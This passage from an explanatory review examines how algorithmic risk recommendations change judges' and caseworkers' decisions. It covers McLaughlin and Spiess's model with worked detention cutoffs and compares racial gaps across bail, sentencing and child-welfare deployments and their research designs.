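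The preliminary results support the model only in part. When the researchers compared men and women of the same age and education, participants rated them about equally, even with pooled averages. Participants misjudged how gender, age and education combine rather than simply marking women down. A math quiz also differs greatly from a bail hearing, where the law may forbid a score that uses race and many people would object to one even if it worked. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture some reasons for leaving such facts out.

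### When advice changes the stakes

An official can read a risk score correctly and still decide badly because of it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who personally suffers more from a mistake made against a recommendation than from other mistakes.

Suppose detaining someone who would have behaved costs 1 unit, and releasing someone who then fails costs 3. A judge who wants to keep the total cost low should release whenever the chance of failure is no higher than:

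cutoff = cost of needless detention ÷ (cost of needless detention + cost of failed release) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

If the algorithm recommends detention, but the judge releases the person and it goes wrong, newspapers will report that the judge ignored the warning. This adds 6 units to the judge's loss from a failed release, bringing it to 9, so the cutoff falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 15 percent, after taking the recommendation into account, stays in jail. A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If it adds 1 unit to the judge's loss from a needless detention, the cutoff rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40 percent.

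McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why mistakes weigh more on people who have gone against a recommendation. Institutions scrutinize failures more closely when someone has ignored advice, as with doctors who face malpractice suits. People also tend to feel losses more sharply than gains, and a recommendation may set the point from which they measure a loss. The effect should be stronger when the advice is to detain, because the opposite error, detaining someone needlessly, rarely comes to light.

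The harm comes from lost information. A judge who has learned something reassuring in the courtroom will act on it less often after a recommendation to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this loss can outweigh what the algorithm adds, making a recommendation worse than none. This could not happen if the official interpreted the advice correctly and faced no extra penalty for departing from it.

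McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the recommendation that distorts decisions less often, or having the algorithm make no recommendation in borderline cases. They prove that if the algorithm can withhold a recommendation, some version of it lets the official do at least as well as either the official or the algorithm would alone. Allegheny's tool already makes no recommendation for scores in the middle of its range, but it still shows the number, and McLaughlin and Spiess point out that officials may read a number as advice.

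How much this matters in court depends on how much useful information judges have that the algorithm lacks. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Stronger pressure to follow the algorithm would have done little harm there, except among the one judge in ten who used private information well.

McLaughlin and Spiess do not divide people into groups, but a small extension of their model produces unequal decisions. Suppose a release recommendation raises the cutoff for detention to 40 percent for a judge who fears criticism for needless detention, and leaves it at 25 percent for a judge who doesn't. The first judge releases a defendant with a 30 percent risk, while the second detains them. If the second judge hears more cases with Black defendants, a racial gap opens between people with the same score and the same recommendation.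 Albright suggests the same kind of explanation for Kentucky, based on protection from blame instead of fear of criticism. Both explanations depend on how much judges mind criticism or blame, which nobody has measured.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the racial gap in the deployed system with the gap under the human alone and under the algorithm alone.

| Place and decision | Recommendation or default | Most overrides | Gap against human alone | Gap against algorithm alone | Research design |
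|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail | No money bail for low and moderate risk | Harsher | Wider (9.3 points, from 1.4) | Wider (9.3, against 3.3) | Before and after with a comparison group; score cutoffs |
| Virginia, sentencing for drug and property crimes | Alternative to custody for low scores | Harsher | No detectable change statewide; wider in courts that used the score most | Unclear; varies with the rule simulated | Before and after with a comparison group; score cutoffs; simulation |
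| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Detention for the top new-arrest score, release for others | Slightly more toward detention | Unknown | Wider for most judges | Judges on rotating shifts |
| Dane County, bail | Cash bail or signature bond, from a matrix | More lenient | No significant change | No published gap; more needless cash bail for non-white defendants under the algorithm | Randomized trial |
| Allegheny County, investigations | Investigate the highest scores, dismiss some of the lowest | More lenient, against a cutoff of 15 | Narrower, by 0.7 or 3.3 points depending on the study | Narrower (7.1, against 17.9) | Before and after; replay of the scores |
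| Colorado county, investigations | None | Not applicable | Perhaps narrower, but few Black children | Narrower for Hispanic and low-income children | Randomized trial; simulation |
| US federal probation, risk labels | The tool's label | Harsher | Unknown | Shifted toward harsher labels for white people | Comparison of two labels for each person |

The effect of overrides on the gap depends on how they differ between groups, not on whether they are harsher or more lenient overall. Harsher overrides widened the gap in Kentucky but moved it in the opposite direction in federal probation.

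Replaying an algorithm on old cases shows the gap that would result if the algorithm alone made the decisions. The replay requires only the algorithm's recommendations, so it avoids the missing outcomes problem that affects comparisons of accuracy. But someone has to choose the decision rule, and the replay assumes that nothing else about the agency would change. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise purely theoretical for Allegheny, where the county never designed its tool to run without human supervision.

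A before-and-after study can show how the deployed system differs from people deciding alone if the groups being compared would otherwise have followed parallel trends. But it can't easily separate the score's effect from that of other changes made at about the same time. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania widened its legal definition of child abuse and the list of people who must report it, two years before Allegheny introduced its tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues controlled for the type of allegation and the type of reporter, and found no sign that the trends for Black and white children had begun to diverge before the tool was introduced.

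Comparisons at a score cutoff isolate the effect of a label or recommendation only for people with scores near that cutoff, so they provide little evidence about the gap in decisions across a whole court.

The rotating shifts in the mid-Atlantic city allowed researchers to compare release rates among people with the same underlying risk. But every judge saw the score, so the researchers could not tell from this design how judges would have decided without it.

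A large enough randomized trial gives the cleanest comparison between decisions made with and without a score, though it does not explain why officials override the score. If the agency also calculates and stores the recommendation when it hides the score, as Dane County did, researchers can measure all three gaps on the same population.
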